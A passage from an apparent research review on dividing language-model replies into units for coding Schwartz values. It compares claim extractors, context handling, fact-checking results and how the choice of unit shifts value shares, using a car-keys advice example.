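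A list of extracted claims can fail to capture the advice in a reply, as one of the examples shows. Someone asks for the quickest way to lose weight, and the answer mentions two harmful methods, says "however do not recommend", and adds that quick weight loss is never healthy. VeriScore returns no claims. MedScore keeps the statements about health but not the recommendation against the methods. FActScore returns nine claims, including "The recommendation is not being made", but a coder who read that claim alone wouldn't know what the writer was advising against.

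### What human readers found in 2026

In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B Llama model to extract claims and compared it with earlier methods. Across six test settings, FActScore extracted an average of 22.9 claims per text, VeriScore 8.3, their model 8.1 and the program by Lu and colleagues 1.7.

Three of the co-authors also judged the claims that four methods extracted from 25 replies (429 sentences), without knowing which method had produced which list. FActScore's claims were about as complete as those of VeriScore and the new model, but they scored close to zero for uniqueness.

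That score makes the redundancy look worse than it is, because the annotators gave each sentence a single yes or no for uniqueness, and one duplicate among ten claims was enough for a "no". It means that nearly every sentence produced some overlapping claims, which fits the MedScore annotations, where about a quarter of FActScore's claims were redundant.

The completeness scores should be read with similar care, because Magomere and colleagues measure whether a list covers the verifiable facts in a sentence. A method that skips all advice can therefore still count as complete. Results for the same method can also differ between studies. VeriScore did well in Magomere and colleagues' test but poorly in Metropolitansky and Larson's.

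The program by Lu and colleagues produced very coarse lists for long replies from Microsoft's Copilot, with only 1.7 claims per reply. A verifier that used these claims recognised 94% of the replies labelled as supported but only 8% of those labelled as unsupported. Magomere and colleagues suggest that a few false statements are hard to find inside a large claim that is mostly true. A value that appears in one sentence of a long reply could be missed in the same way.

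Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, found that scoring claims generally works better than scoring sentences for estimating which parts of a reply a model may have made up. The advantage of claims may be smaller for value coding, because a sentence can easily be half true, but most sentences in ValuesML that express a value express only one.

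### Four faults and their effect on value codes

These studies describe the faults of extractors in different terms, but four of them matter most for value coding:

| Fault | Example from the car-keys reply | Effect on which values appear | Effect on counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The list leaves out S2. | A value can vanish. | Too low for the lost value |
| Duplication | The list contains S1 twice, in different words. | None | Too high for the repeated value |
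| Invention | S4 becomes "The user's father is unsafe to drive." | A value can appear or change direction. | Too high for the added value |
| Uneven splitting | S1 and S2 become one claim, and S3 becomes three. | None | Too high for the finely split value |

Invented claims can be hard to notice. S4 says that a doctor can test whether the father is safe to drive, but the invented claim says that he is unsafe. *MedScore* gives a real example, in which a reply says what doctors may recommend "if the tests are rare or uncommon" and FActScore extracts "The tests are rare". Leaving out a condition can do similar harm, as when a claim from S2 omits the word "before".

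Researchers can repair some faults after extraction. Wanner and colleagues recommend deleting every claim that the source sentence doesn't support, which removes most invented claims. Researchers can also delete duplicates if they come from the same passage. But if the reply itself repeats that the decision is the father's, the repetition should count. Omissions are harder to repair because the list of claims doesn't show what is missing.

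The three DecMetrics scores don't detect uneven splitting, because a list can be complete, correct and free of repetition while dividing one topic more finely than another. Overall average atomicity would hide it too. Calculating the average separately for each value is more useful. If claims about autonomy average 1 and claims about safety average 0, the extractor puts twice as much content into each autonomy claim.

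### A completeness check for value content

Researchers validated all of these measures on factual content, so a high score doesn't show that a list preserves values. A direct check would start with human readers:

1. Two or more people read a sample of replies, mark every passage that expresses a value, and note the value and whether the passage supports or opposes it. They do this before seeing any extracted units.
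2. They compare their marks and agree on a final set of passages.
3. The extractor divides the same replies.
4. Someone else looks for a unit that preserves each passage, with the same value, direction and strength.

If *M* is the set of marked passages, the result is:

value completeness = (1 / |*M*|) × Σ 1[at least one unit preserves *m*], summed over every passage *m* in *M*.

Suppose the readers mark S1 to S4. The eight unfiltered claims preserve all four passages, so value completeness is 4/4 = 1. The six claims that pass a strict verifiability filter preserve only S3 and S4, so completeness falls to 2/4 = 0.5. Separate figures for each value are more informative, because the filtered claims preserve both safety passages but lose both autonomy passages.

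The audit of GPV's parser lacked the first step. This step also differs from a test in *MedScore* that used passages people had marked as causes, suggestions or information. That test mainly checked whether each claim came from a marked passage, and it checked for omissions only by penalising answers that yielded no claims at all. For values, it is useful to check in both directions, because marked passages without a matching unit are omissions and value-coded units without a marked passage may be inventions.

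The readers will disagree about exact wording, as span coders do, so a match should depend on a passage's meaning, not its boundaries. Where they can't agree whether a passage expresses a value, reporting results with and without it makes sense. The number of units should appear next to the completeness score, because an extractor that returned the entire reply as one unit would score 1.

The sample doesn't have to be huge. With 200 marked passages and a result of 90%, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points, or somewhat more if many passages come from the same replies. Rare values need a larger sample, because if a value has only five marked passages, missing one by chance could lower its result from 100% to 80%.

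## Coding a unit alone, in context, or not dividing the reply at all

Dividing a reply into units can lead to wrong codes even when every value-laden passage is kept, because the words that settle what a passage means are often in another unit. Researchers can write the missing context into the unit, show it to the coder separately, or check each code against the whole reply afterwards. They can also leave the reply undivided, which was more accurate in several fact-checking studies.

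### What a unit loses when a coder sees it alone

The passages below come from other replies the model might have given to the question about the father's car keys. Each row compares the code the whole passage would get with the code one unit would get if cut out of it.

| What is lost | Passage | Unit | Code for the unit in context | Code for the unit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "It would be wrong to hide the keys for his own good." | "hide the keys for his own good" | supports autonomy | supports safety |
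| Concession | "Although his freedom matters, you should take the keys today." | "his freedom matters" | autonomy, acknowledged but outweighed | supports autonomy |
| Condition | "If he fails a driving test, take the keys." | "take the keys" | supports safety, but only if he fails | supports safety, opposes autonomy |
| Attribution | "Your sister thinks he has lost the right to decide." | "he has lost the right to decide" | no value of the model's own | opposes autonomy |
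| Role | "Talk to him first. He'll be furious if he finds out later." | "He'll be furious if he finds out later." | supports autonomy | no value |

Losing a negation can reverse a signed code. In chat replies, the negating words may be much further from the unit than in this example. A model might list "Hide the keys", "Disconnect the battery" and "Tell him the car is at the garage" under the heading "What to avoid". A coder who sees each bullet alone would conclude that the model recommends deceiving the father.

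Concessions are harder to spot because the code fits the unit. The model wrote that the father's freedom matters, so a presence code for autonomy is correct and a signed code is defensible. But a coder who sees only that unit can't tell that the model puts safety first. A reply that made a polite concession before every order would look respectful of the father's choices.

Without its condition, "take the keys" becomes an order that applies whether or not the father can drive safely. MedScore's prompt includes an instruction to keep conditions for a similar reason. If an attribution is lost, the sister's opinion appears to be the model's.

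A sentence's role matters more to value coders than to fact-checkers, who only need to know whether the sentence is true. "He'll be furious if he finds out later" is a prediction when read alone. After "Talk to him first", it is a reason to be open with the father, but after "Don't tell him", it would be a reason to keep the secret better. Similarly, S3 in the original reply is a medical fact when read alone. To read it as a warning, a coder needs to know that the user asked about taking car keys, so the context includes the user's question too.

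Fact-checkers have found similar losses. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, examined cases where a system judged a text correctly as a whole but wrongly after splitting it. The faults they list include vague pronouns, changes of meaning, and missing causal, comparative and contrastive relations between parts of the text.

These faults may be fairly rare with a good extractor. For *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking long answers to veterinary questions, researchers compared 120 passages with the claims extracted from them. They found problems in 11, including five slight changes of meaning and two unresolved references. Correcting the claims changed the score of an affected passage by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged across all 120. That is reassuring for checking facts, but a slight change of meaning can be serious when coding values, as when "should" becomes "can"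 in a claim from S2.

### Writing the context into the unit

Decontextualisation means rewriting a unit so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text. In S2, this could be as simple as replacing "him" with "the user's father". Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, summarise a 2021 framework by Choi and colleagues with four kinds of edit:

- Replace pronouns and complete partial names.
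- Remove discourse markers, words such as "however" and "therefore" that link a sentence to the previous one.
- Add phrases that place the sentence within the wider passage.
- Add background information.

Removing discourse markers makes a factual sentence read more naturally by itself, but it is a bad rule for value coding because "however" may be the only sign that a sentence overrides the concession before it.

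Adding context also counteracts splitting, because it can spread an error from one claim to the others. Wanner and colleagues illustrate this with a false biography, in which Quentin Tarantino "was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema". Splitting the sentence gives three claims: he was a director, he worked in 1930s cinema, and he was highly influential. Only the second is false. If a model then adds context to each claim, the first becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", and the other two also mention the 1930s, so all three are false.

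Adding context before splitting causes a different problem. The model inserts "an American filmmaker" after Tarantino's name so that the sentence makes sense alone, and the splitter turns this into a separate claim. That fact also appears in an earlier sentence of the biography, so it counts twice.

Values can spread from one claim to another in the same way. An extractor might rewrite S4 as "A doctor can test whether the user's father, who should decide for himself, is safe to drive." The rewrite is consistent with the reply, but it makes a claim about safety express autonomy too. If the extractor adds the same phrase to every claim, the model will seem to assert the father's right to decide throughout the reply, although it did so only once.

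Wanner and colleagues' solution is to have a language model write two versions of each claim, one bare and one with context. The verifier judges only the bare claim and uses the version with context to understand it. They tested this on biographies by twelve language models, the same biographies used in the earlier comparison of seven methods.

| What the verifier judged | Claims it found supported |
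|---|---|
| Bare claims | 35.9% |
| Claims with the context written in | 47.7% |
| Bare claims, with the other version as context | 51.6% |

Showing the verifier the context along with the bare claims changed 17.0% of the verdicts, nearly always from unsupported to supported. Many bare claims probably failed only because it was unclear who they were about. When the verifier judged the rewritten claims instead, almost half of the changes from unsupported to supported were in claims where the rewriting had replaced a pronoun.

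The scores are weaker evidence, because a higher percentage doesn't mean more of the verdicts are right, and the verifier was an old 7B Llama model. A current model might need less help. Wanner and colleagues also say the method isn't meant for debatable claims such as opinions. The paired format is still useful for value coding, since a coder can read that the father has the right to decide without coding it again in S4.

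### Attaching the context as labelled details

TriQua, the method by Liu and colleagues, keeps context in labelled fields attached to a core fact. One of their examples is the claim that France has a population of 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. The core fact is that France has 64.5 million people, and the year and the exclusion are "qualifiers". The verifier can mark each part wrong separately.

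A fact with *m* qualifiers counts as *m* + 1 units, and the score of a text is:

TriQuaScore = supported units / all units, with duplicates counted once.

If only the year in the French example is wrong, the score is 2/3.

Qualifiers can record a time, place, cause, sequence, source or constraint. TriQua's own prompt excludes advice, but a value coder could borrow the format:

| Passage | Core | Qualifiers |
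|---|---|---|
| "Although his freedom matters, you should take the keys today." | The user should take the keys. | despite: the father's freedom; time: today |
| "If he fails a driving test, take the keys." | The user should take the keys. | condition: the father fails a driving test |
| "Your sister thinks he has lost the right to decide." | The father has lost the right to decide. | source: the user's sister |

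The first row keeps the concession and shows which way the model decided, but the researcher would still need a rule for counting the concession. TriQua counts every qualifier as a unit. That makes sense for checking facts, but a qualifier like "today" expresses no value, and a value the model mentions only to overrule arguably shouldn't count as much as one it acts on. Reasons are also harder to record this way, because a reason and the recommendation it supports are often in separate sentences.

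Liu and colleagues tested TriQua on 157 ChatGPT biographies in which people had already marked each fact as supported or not. They compared it with VeriScore and with RefChecker, which divides text into facts without qualifiers. With each of five open models, TriQua's scores were closest to the human ones. Its average error was between 0.079 and 0.085, compared with 0.087 to 0.090 for VeriScore and 0.085 to 0.101 for RefChecker.

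The advantage over VeriScore was less than one percentage point every time. The human scores also count small facts separately, which probably favours a method that counts qualifiers separately. When Liu and colleagues scored each fact and its qualifiers as a single claim, the results matched the human scores less well. The test suggests a method can keep context without losing accuracy, at least for biographies.

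### Checking the result against the whole text

Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, let a model judge the parts first and bring the whole claim back afterwards. Their method, SIFT, has four steps:

1. A language model divides a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and ignores any that don't apply.
2. For each part, it copies out passages from the evidence that support or contradict it.
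3. The results for the parts give a provisional verdict on the claim.
4. The model checks whether any passage supports or contradicts the claim as a whole, and revises the verdict if necessary.

The last step matters because the evidence can match every part of a claim without supporting the claim as a whole. One document might confirm that a minister visited Paris and another that someone signed a treaty there in May, but neither shows that the minister signed it.

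The table gives the accuracy of three small models on FEVER, a dataset of short factual claims.

| Model | Whole claim only | Parts only | Parts, then whole claim (SIFT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 88.2% | 64.6% | 84.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.7% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.7% | 61.1% | 78.7% |

Gemma's accuracy fell by 27.6 percentage points when it judged the parts alone. Dey and Collomosse ran the same comparison on four datasets, and splitting reduced accuracy in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. SIFT recovered 53.2% of the lost accuracy across those ten, but in eight it was still less accurate than judging the whole claim directly.

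SIFT cited evidence better than direct judging did, which gave readers better grounds for checking a verdict. Dey and Collomosse used a separate model to measure how often the cited passages implied a claim that the system had called supported. SIFT's percentage was higher in eleven of the twelve combinations. For Gemma on FEVER, it was 59.3%, compared with 49.7% for direct judging. Direct judging was still usually the better choice for the verdict alone.

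A value coder could adapt this by coding each unit alone, then reading the whole reply and confirming or changing each code. The coder would first code "His freedom matters" as supporting autonomy, then note that the model gave priority to safety. If the researcher keeps the first and final codes, comparing them also shows how often context changed a code. But if the extractor left out S2, rereading the listed units can't restore it, so the coder must also be allowed to add units.

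### What context does to value codes

The best direct evidence on values comes from Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*. They used the English version of ValuesML and asked models which of Schwartz's nineteen values a target sentence expresses. The target stayed the same while the surrounding text varied:

- Sentence: the target alone.
- Window: the target with up to two sentences on either side.
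- Document: the target with the full document, or as much of the text around it as fits into 824 tokens for the smaller models.

Yeste and Rosso trained the smaller models, two versions of DeBERTa with 184 million and 435 million parameters, on labelled sentences from the same collection. They gave three larger models, with 12 to 123 billion parameters, instructions and one-line definitions of the values but no labelled examples (a zero-shot setup). All of them coded the same 14,569 test sentences. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the nineteen values.

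| Model | Sentence | Window | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-base | .260 | .280 | .285 |
| DeBERTa-large | .242 | .207 | .280 |
| Gemma 3 12B | .198 | .194 | .181 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | .215 | .193 | .171 |
| Mistral Large 123B | .208 | .216 | .202 |

The full document helped both trained models in each of three training runs. It made all three zero-shot models worse, though Mistral only slightly. Yeste and Rosso suggest that a trained model can learn how to use the surrounding text, whereas for a zero-shot model it mostly adds unrelated content. The gains were largest for hedonism, face and tradition, which are hard to recognise in a sentence that describes an event but not the motive behind it.

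Adding a window of two sentences on either side helped DeBERTa-base but hurt DeBERTa-large. This condition is the closest to the car-keys reply, because the window around S3 would cover the entire reply. Showing a model the rest of a short reply therefore may not improve its codes.

Two researchers who differed only in how much context they gave a model could also report similar accuracy but disagree about the labels of many sentences. Giving DeBERTa-base the full document changed only 4.3% of its label decisions. But each sentence involves nineteen decisions, one for each value, so this is about 0.8 changes per sentence, and 52.8% of sentences ended up with a different set of labels. Of those sentences, 25% became exactly correct, 18% stopped being correct, and the rest were wrong both before and after. The first two groups make up roughly 13% and 10% of the whole test set.

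As another kind of context, Yeste and Rosso wrote 58 short notes on the values, such as how to tell personal from societal security, and gave the models the two most similar to each input. This raised the average score of every model at every context length, by .013 to .030. Qwen scored .241 with the target sentence and two notes, and .171 with the full document and no notes.

To find out why the notes helped, they replaced them with random ones. Random notes helped Gemma little or not at all, so it needed notes relevant to the sentence. DeBERTa-base did almost as well with random notes as with relevant ones (.311 compared with .314, with the full document), probably because it had learned what the labels mean from the notes during training. For a researcher who prompts a model to code values, a relevant coding rule may therefore be more useful than extra paragraphs of the text.

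Extra information can also lead a model to code the topic instead of the sentence. In one test document, a commissioner concedes that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better. Without the notes, DeBERTa-base correctly labelled this sentence conformity–rules. With them, it added security–societal, which one note described and which was correct for another sentence in the document. A coder who has just read about crashes and driving tests could make a similar mistake with S5 in the car-keys reply and code it for safety.

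The test has several limits. The texts are news articles and manifestos averaging 28 sentences, so the full document contains far more unrelated material than a typical chat reply. The zero-shot models are open models from 2024 and 2025, and each ran once. Yeste and Rosso describe these models' scores as a floor, because examples in the prompt or further training might change the ranking. A current frontier model may be much better at ignoring irrelevant text.

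The labels also record only whether a value is present. "His freedom matters" expresses autonomy with or without "although" in front of it, so the label can stay the same when the "although" is cut off. Negation and attribution often don't change whether a value is present either. Context could therefore be more useful for signed codes than these results suggest.

### Fact-checking studies that favour leaving the text whole

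If a unit needs so much context, the reply may not be worth dividing at all. Results from fact-checking studies are mixed. Hu and colleagues compared verdicts on whole texts with verdicts that combined the scores of extracted claims. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a verifier's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts. Guessing would score 50%. AlignScore and MiniCheck are fact-checking models.

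| Text | Verifier | Whole text | VeriScore claims | FActScore claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT replies | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT replies | GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

Splitting tended to help weak verifiers and hurt strong ones. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Each claim is easier to judge than the whole text, but each additional claim adds a chance of error in extraction or in the search for evidence. A verifier that can already handle the whole text gains little from the easier claims and is still affected by the errors.

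Better splitting recovered much of the lost accuracy. When a model looked for faults in its FActScore claims and rewrote them, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the ChatGPT replies rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its accuracy on whole replies. Lu and colleagues address the same trade-off by using the verifier's confidence to decide how far to split.

Other studies also found that splitting has no reliable benefit:

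- In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialised models, while multiplying the cost by two to four.
- In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting lowered performance on claims about numbers, mainly because some of the sub-questions concerned side issues and led the model's reasoning astray.
- In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on one dataset when each part came with its own matching evidence. On another dataset, where every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim, F1 fell by 0.07.

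Part of this doesn't apply to value coding, where nobody has to search for evidence. Mistakes also combine differently. Suppose a claim has three parts, all true, and a verifier judges each part correctly 95% of the time. If the verifier accepts the claim only when all three parts pass, and its errors are independent, it reaches the right verdict about 86% of the time (0.95³). A value coder doesn't have to combine the units into one verdict, so a wrong code for S3 leaves the codes for S1 and S2 unchanged.

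Someone who judges a text as a whole can also miss a part that differs from the rest, as Magomere and colleagues suspected happens with large claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes claims with three parts, two with strong support and one that the evidence contradicts. A model that judges such a claim in one pass may overlook the contradicted part and call the whole claim supported.

### A fairer comparison of split and whole answers

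Prompts that ask a model to split an answer are usually longer and more detailed than prompts that ask for a single verdict, which makes the two hard to compare. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) therefore matches their level of detail. Xinran Zhang released the first version in March 2026 as *Rethinking Atomic Decomposition for LLM Judges*.

Zhang gave language models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, an answer and a reference answer, and asked them to judge the answer supported, partially supported or unsupported. Zhang compared four kinds of prompt: split the answer into claims, judge the answer as a whole, split the reference and check whether the answer covers each part, or split both. The answers came from three question-answering datasets, with 400 from each.

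On ASQA, whose questions call for longer answers, judging the whole answer was 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points more accurate than splitting it into claims, depending on the judge. Most of the difference came from partially supported answers, which Zhang made by leaving out half of the benchmark's answer. Every claim in such an answer is true, so a judge that checks the claims one by one finds nothing wrong and can miss what was left out. The gap remained when Zhang reworded the prompts, told the splitting judge to consider completeness or changed the limit on output length.

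Splitting the reference worked better still on ASQA, beating whole-answer judging by 12.5 to 21.3 points, because it gave the judge a list of what the answer should contain. The ranking changed on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, where splitting the answer was competitive with judging it whole, and significantly better for two judges.

The ranking also depends on what "supported" means. Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand and disagreed with nine of the original labels, all for incomplete answers that Zhang considered correct. One gave 6 December 1865 as the date when the US states ratified the 13th Amendment, but left out when Congress had passed it. Under Zhang's labels, splitting the answer did better for all three judges tested, though only by one or two answers out of 60. The ranking can therefore reverse when an incomplete but correct answer counts as supported,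 but the sample is very small and only one person labelled it, so it doesn't show which method people would generally prefer.

These results are a good reason not to divide a reply when a researcher needs only one overall verdict, but they are weaker evidence against dividing it to code values. The judges split and judged each answer within a single prompt, so the study doesn't show how a separate extractor and coder would perform. They also compared answers with a reference, and advice about a father's driving has no reference answer. A verdict on the whole reply also doesn't locate or measure each value, and neither do the lists from *Values in the Wild*.

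The ASQA result does show a weakness of dividing replies, though. If the model had never mentioned the father's wishes, none of the units would concern autonomy, and a coder working through them would have no reason to notice the omission. Splitting the reference solved this problem for Zhang's judges, and a coder can use a list of values in a similar way. After coding the units, the coder can go through Schwartz's nineteen values, note which were at stake in the user's question, and record any of those that the reply never addresses.

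## How the choice of unit changes each value's share

In a reply with the list of units *U*, the share of a value *v* is the proportion of units coded for it:

share(*v*) = (1 / |*U*|) × Σ 1[*u* is coded for *v*], summed over every unit *u* in *U*.

Researchers can also combine codes in other ways, such as weighting some units more than others, but the simple share is the easiest to check.

The table gives the shares for the car-keys reply. They are all based on the same judgements: S1 and S2 serve autonomy, S3 and S4 serve safety, and S5 serves neither.

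| What is counted | Autonomy | Safety | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 2/5 = 40% | 2/5 = 40% | 1/5 = 20% |
| Claims, without a filter | 2/8 = 25% | 5/8 = 62.5% | 1/8 = 12.5% |
| Claims, after a strict verifiability filter | 0/6 = 0% | 5/6 = 83% | 1/6 = 17% |
| Words in coded sentences | 18/52 = 35% | 28/52 = 54% | 6/52 = 12% |
| Words in minimal spans | 7/20 = 35% | 13/20 = 65% | – |
| Perceptions, list of four | 2/4 = 50% | 2/4 = 50% | – |
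| Perceptions, list of five | 1/5 = 20% | 4/5 = 80% | – |

A coder who counts sentences would find safety and autonomy balanced in the reply, but one who counts claims would find two and a half times as much safety as autonomy. With a strict filter, the coder counting claims would find no autonomy.

The rows measure different things. Words measure how much space a value takes up, and claims measure how many separate statements serve it. Sentences are somewhere in between, since a writer can put one point or several into a sentence. None of them measures how much the reply would sway a reader. Only the filtered row clearly misdescribes the reply, because it leaves out two of the reply's sentences.

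### Why claims favour some values

The gap between sentence shares and claim shares follows a simple rule. The derivation below takes a few lines of algebra and doesn't come from a published study.

Suppose a reply has *n* sentences. Let *c* be 1 for a sentence that serves the value and 0 for one that doesn't, and let *k* be the number of claims an extractor makes from the sentence. Assume that every claim inherits the code of its sentence. Then, with each mean taken over the *n* sentences:

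- Sentence share = mean(*c*)
- Claim share = Σ *kc* / Σ *k* = mean(*kc*) / mean(*k*)

Subtracting the first from the second gives:

claim share − sentence share = [mean(*kc*) − mean(*k*) × mean(*c*)] / mean(*k*) = cov(*k*, *c*) / mean(*k*).

The covariance, cov(*k*, *c*), is positive if the sentences that serve the value produce more claims than average, and negative if they produce fewer.

| Sentence | Claims (*k*) | Autonomy (*c*) | Safety (*c*) |
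|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| S4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| S5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

For safety, mean(*kc*) is (3 + 2)/5 = 1, so the covariance is 1 − 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.36. Dividing by 1.6 gives 0.225, which is the rise in share from 40% to 62.5%. For autonomy, the covariance is 0.4 − 0.64 = −0.24, and dividing by 1.6 gives −0.15, which is the fall from 40% to 25%.

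In an equivalent formula that is easier to use, a value's claim share is its sentence share multiplied by the average number of claims in sentences that serve the value, divided by the average for all sentences. Safety sentences average 2.5 claims and all sentences average 1.6, so safety's claim share is 0.4 × 2.5/1.6 = 0.625.

Values that a model argues for with lists of facts therefore gain share when a researcher switches from sentences to claims, and values that it states once lose share. Safety will often gain in practical advice, because dangers come with causes, symptoms and tests that an extractor can separate, while "It's his decision" is a single claim for autonomy. Autonomy would also gain if a reply listed the father's choices, as in "He could drive only in daylight, take a refresher course or swap the car for taxis", which can be split into three claims.

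Splitting more finely does not by itself change the shares. If an extractor made twice as many claims from every sentence, both the covariance and the mean would double, so each value's share would stay the same. This helps to explain why the average FActScore was the same for the coarsest and finest prompts that Wanner and colleagues tested. A high average number of claims is therefore not evidence that an extractor is biased towards any value.

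The rule also covers other ways of counting the content of whole sentences. Counting words instead of claims gives *k* values of 8, 10, 14, 14 and 6, and safety's share rises by 1.44/10.4 = 0.14, from 40% to 54%. A verifiability filter sets *k* to 0 for the sentences it removes, so the five values become 0, 0, 3, 2 and 1. Autonomy's share then falls by 0.48/1.2 = 0.40, from 40% to 0%.

To see how large the shift could get, it helps to rewrite the covariance using the correlation *r* between the number of claims and the code:

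shift = *r* × [sd(*k*) / mean(*k*)] × √(*s*(1 − *s*)), where *s* is the sentence share and sd is the standard deviation.

In the car-keys reply, sd(*k*)/mean(*k*) is 0.8/1.6 = 0.5 and the square root is 0.49, so the share of a value with a sentence share of 40% can move by at most about 0.245. Safety's share moves by 0.225, close to the maximum for this amount of splitting, because *r* is very high, at 0.92. Shares in most real replies should shift less.

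The assumption that claims inherit their sentence's code will sometimes fail. For example, the claim that "there should be a conversation" no longer expresses autonomy once it is split off from S2. Any difference beyond the one the formula predicts then comes from changes in the codes, so we can separate the effect of counting from the effect of reading a smaller piece of text.

### Uncoded units, double codes and duplicates

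Units that serve no value count in the denominator unless the researcher removes them. Without S5, autonomy and safety each have 2 of 4 sentences, or 50%. Removing these units raises every value's share within a reply by the same factor, so it can't change which value has the largest share.

Counting sentences that express no value can change comparisons between replies. Suppose a second model writes S1 to S4 and then six sentences about how to book a driving test. Autonomy has 2 of 10 sentences, half its share in the original reply, even though both replies express respect for the father's wishes in the same words. The effect can be large in real texts too. About half of the sentences in ValuesML express no value, and leaving them out raises the share of security–societal from 8.6% to 16.8%.

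Spans and perceptions already exclude most uncoded text, so autonomy's 35% share of span words should be compared with its 50% share of value-coded sentences. This makes the drop larger than it appears in the table.

Sentences that serve two values cause a different problem. Suppose S5 were "It's his decision, but with his eyesight he could kill someone." A sentence coder would count it for both values, giving autonomy and safety 3 of 5 sentences each. These shares add up to 120%, so they shouldn't be presented as parts of a whole. A claim coder would split the sentence at "but" and count one claim for each value, making the shares 3/9 for autonomy and 6/9 for safety. Because each claim inherits only one of the sentence's two codes, the formula would wrongly give autonomy 4/9.

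Duplicate claims raise the share of the value they are coded for. If the extractor returned S1 twice in different words, autonomy would have 3 of 9 claims and safety 5 of 9, or 33% and 56%. The reply would then look more balanced than it does with the clean list of claims. An extractor's error can therefore bring a share closer to the share by sentence, so agreement between two methods doesn't prove that both worked. Duplicates would largely cancel out if they were spread evenly over a reply, but they probably aren't, since a long sentence with many details gives an extractor more to repeat.

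### The same replies scored by sentence, whole and perception

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, used the same classifier to score the same replies by sentence, as wholes and as perceptions. The studies of GPV had not made this comparison.

This was part of a larger study of whether a language model shows the same values when it rates a suggested response, chooses between two responses and writes its own. The researchers gave 5,144 situations to 35 configurations of open models, some trained to follow instructions and some not. The situations came from four datasets and included everyday dilemmas and conflicts over the use of AI. Ratings reliably predicted choices for ten configurations. In another test, the researchers paired each model's own answer with responses written in advance, and all 17 configurations with enough usable data preferred their own.

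For the written part, each model had to give a concise answer on what should be done and why. Chetvergov and colleagues then used five methods to score each of Schwartz's ten values. DeBERTa scores only whether a value is present, while ValueLlama and FULCRA also score whether the text supports or opposes it.

| Unit | Scorer | Replies with any nonzero score | Replies with several active values | Same top value as the sentence method |
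|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, scores averaged | DeBERTa | 97.1% | 1.1% | – |
| Whole reply | DeBERTa | 97.1% | 12.6% | 82.2% |
| GPV perceptions | DeBERTa | 96.3% | 0.3% | 58.8% |
| GPV perceptions | ValueLlama | 53.1% | 26.4% | 31.3% |
| Whole reply | FULCRA | 97.1% | 95.7% | 32.1% |

These figures describe agreement or activity, not accuracy, because the sentence method in the last column is only a point of comparison. A method that disagrees with it may be better.

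Most of the gap between 1.1% and 12.6% could come from averaging, rather than from a classifier finding fewer values when it reads a reply in pieces. A value seems to count as active if its score is at least 0.5, judging by how the published totals fit together. Suppose DeBERTa coded the car-keys reply perfectly, with a score of 1 for each value present in a sentence and 0 for the rest. Self-direction and security would each average 2/5 = 0.4, so no value would count as active under the sentence method. The same classifier, reading the whole reply, could give both values a score of 1. With scores of 0 and 1, a value's average is the share of sentences it appears in, so two values can both reach 0.5 only if each appears in at least half of the sentences.

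The same thing probably explains why only 29.9% of replies had any value at 0.5 or above when scored by sentence, compared with 62.9% when DeBERTa scored them whole. A threshold that makes sense for a value's presence in a whole text is too high for its share.

The last column is more informative because the top value doesn't depend on the threshold. DeBERTa chose a different top value in 17.8% of replies when it read them whole instead of sentence by sentence. The full order of the ten values barely changed, with a median rank correlation of 0.976. So the choice between sentences and whole replies seems to matter mainly when two values are close. The models had to answer concisely, and a one-sentence reply is the same unit under both methods, so the methods might agree less on longer replies.

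With perceptions, the top value differed from the sentence method in 41.2% of replies, and the median rank correlation was 0.842. This is a much bigger change, but using perceptions alters more than where the text is cut. The GPV parser also rewrites what it finds and can leave things out, and phrases such as "believes that" may affect a classifier trained on ordinary arguments. The total change is still the relevant figure for choosing a method, because a researcher who adopts perceptions gets all of these effects together.

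Over thousands of replies, such differences mostly cancel out between sentences and whole replies, but not between sentences and perceptions. Coding by sentence and by whole reply gave the same top value for 71% of model configurations, and across all models security ranked first under both, followed by conformity and benevolence. Coding by sentence and by perception gave the same top value for only 18% of configurations, compared with 58.8% of single replies. With perceptions, universalism ranked first across all models.

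Random disagreement would shrink as the number of replies grows, so this looks like a systematic shift towards particular values. The parser may often restate advice as a general belief about what people deserve, which would sound like universalism, though the study doesn't test this. Using perceptions instead of sentences could change which values rank highest for the same models, even with the same replies and classifier.

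### Changing the scorer matters more

When ValueLlama and DeBERTa scored the same units, the GPV perceptions, they agreed on the top value in just 29.5% of replies, with a median rank correlation of 0.290. Across all models, DeBERTa ranked universalism first, while ValueLlama ranked it ninth out of ten.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Same top value | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
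| Sentences to whole replies | DeBERTa | 82.2% | 0.976 |
| Sentences to perceptions | DeBERTa | 58.8% | 0.842 |
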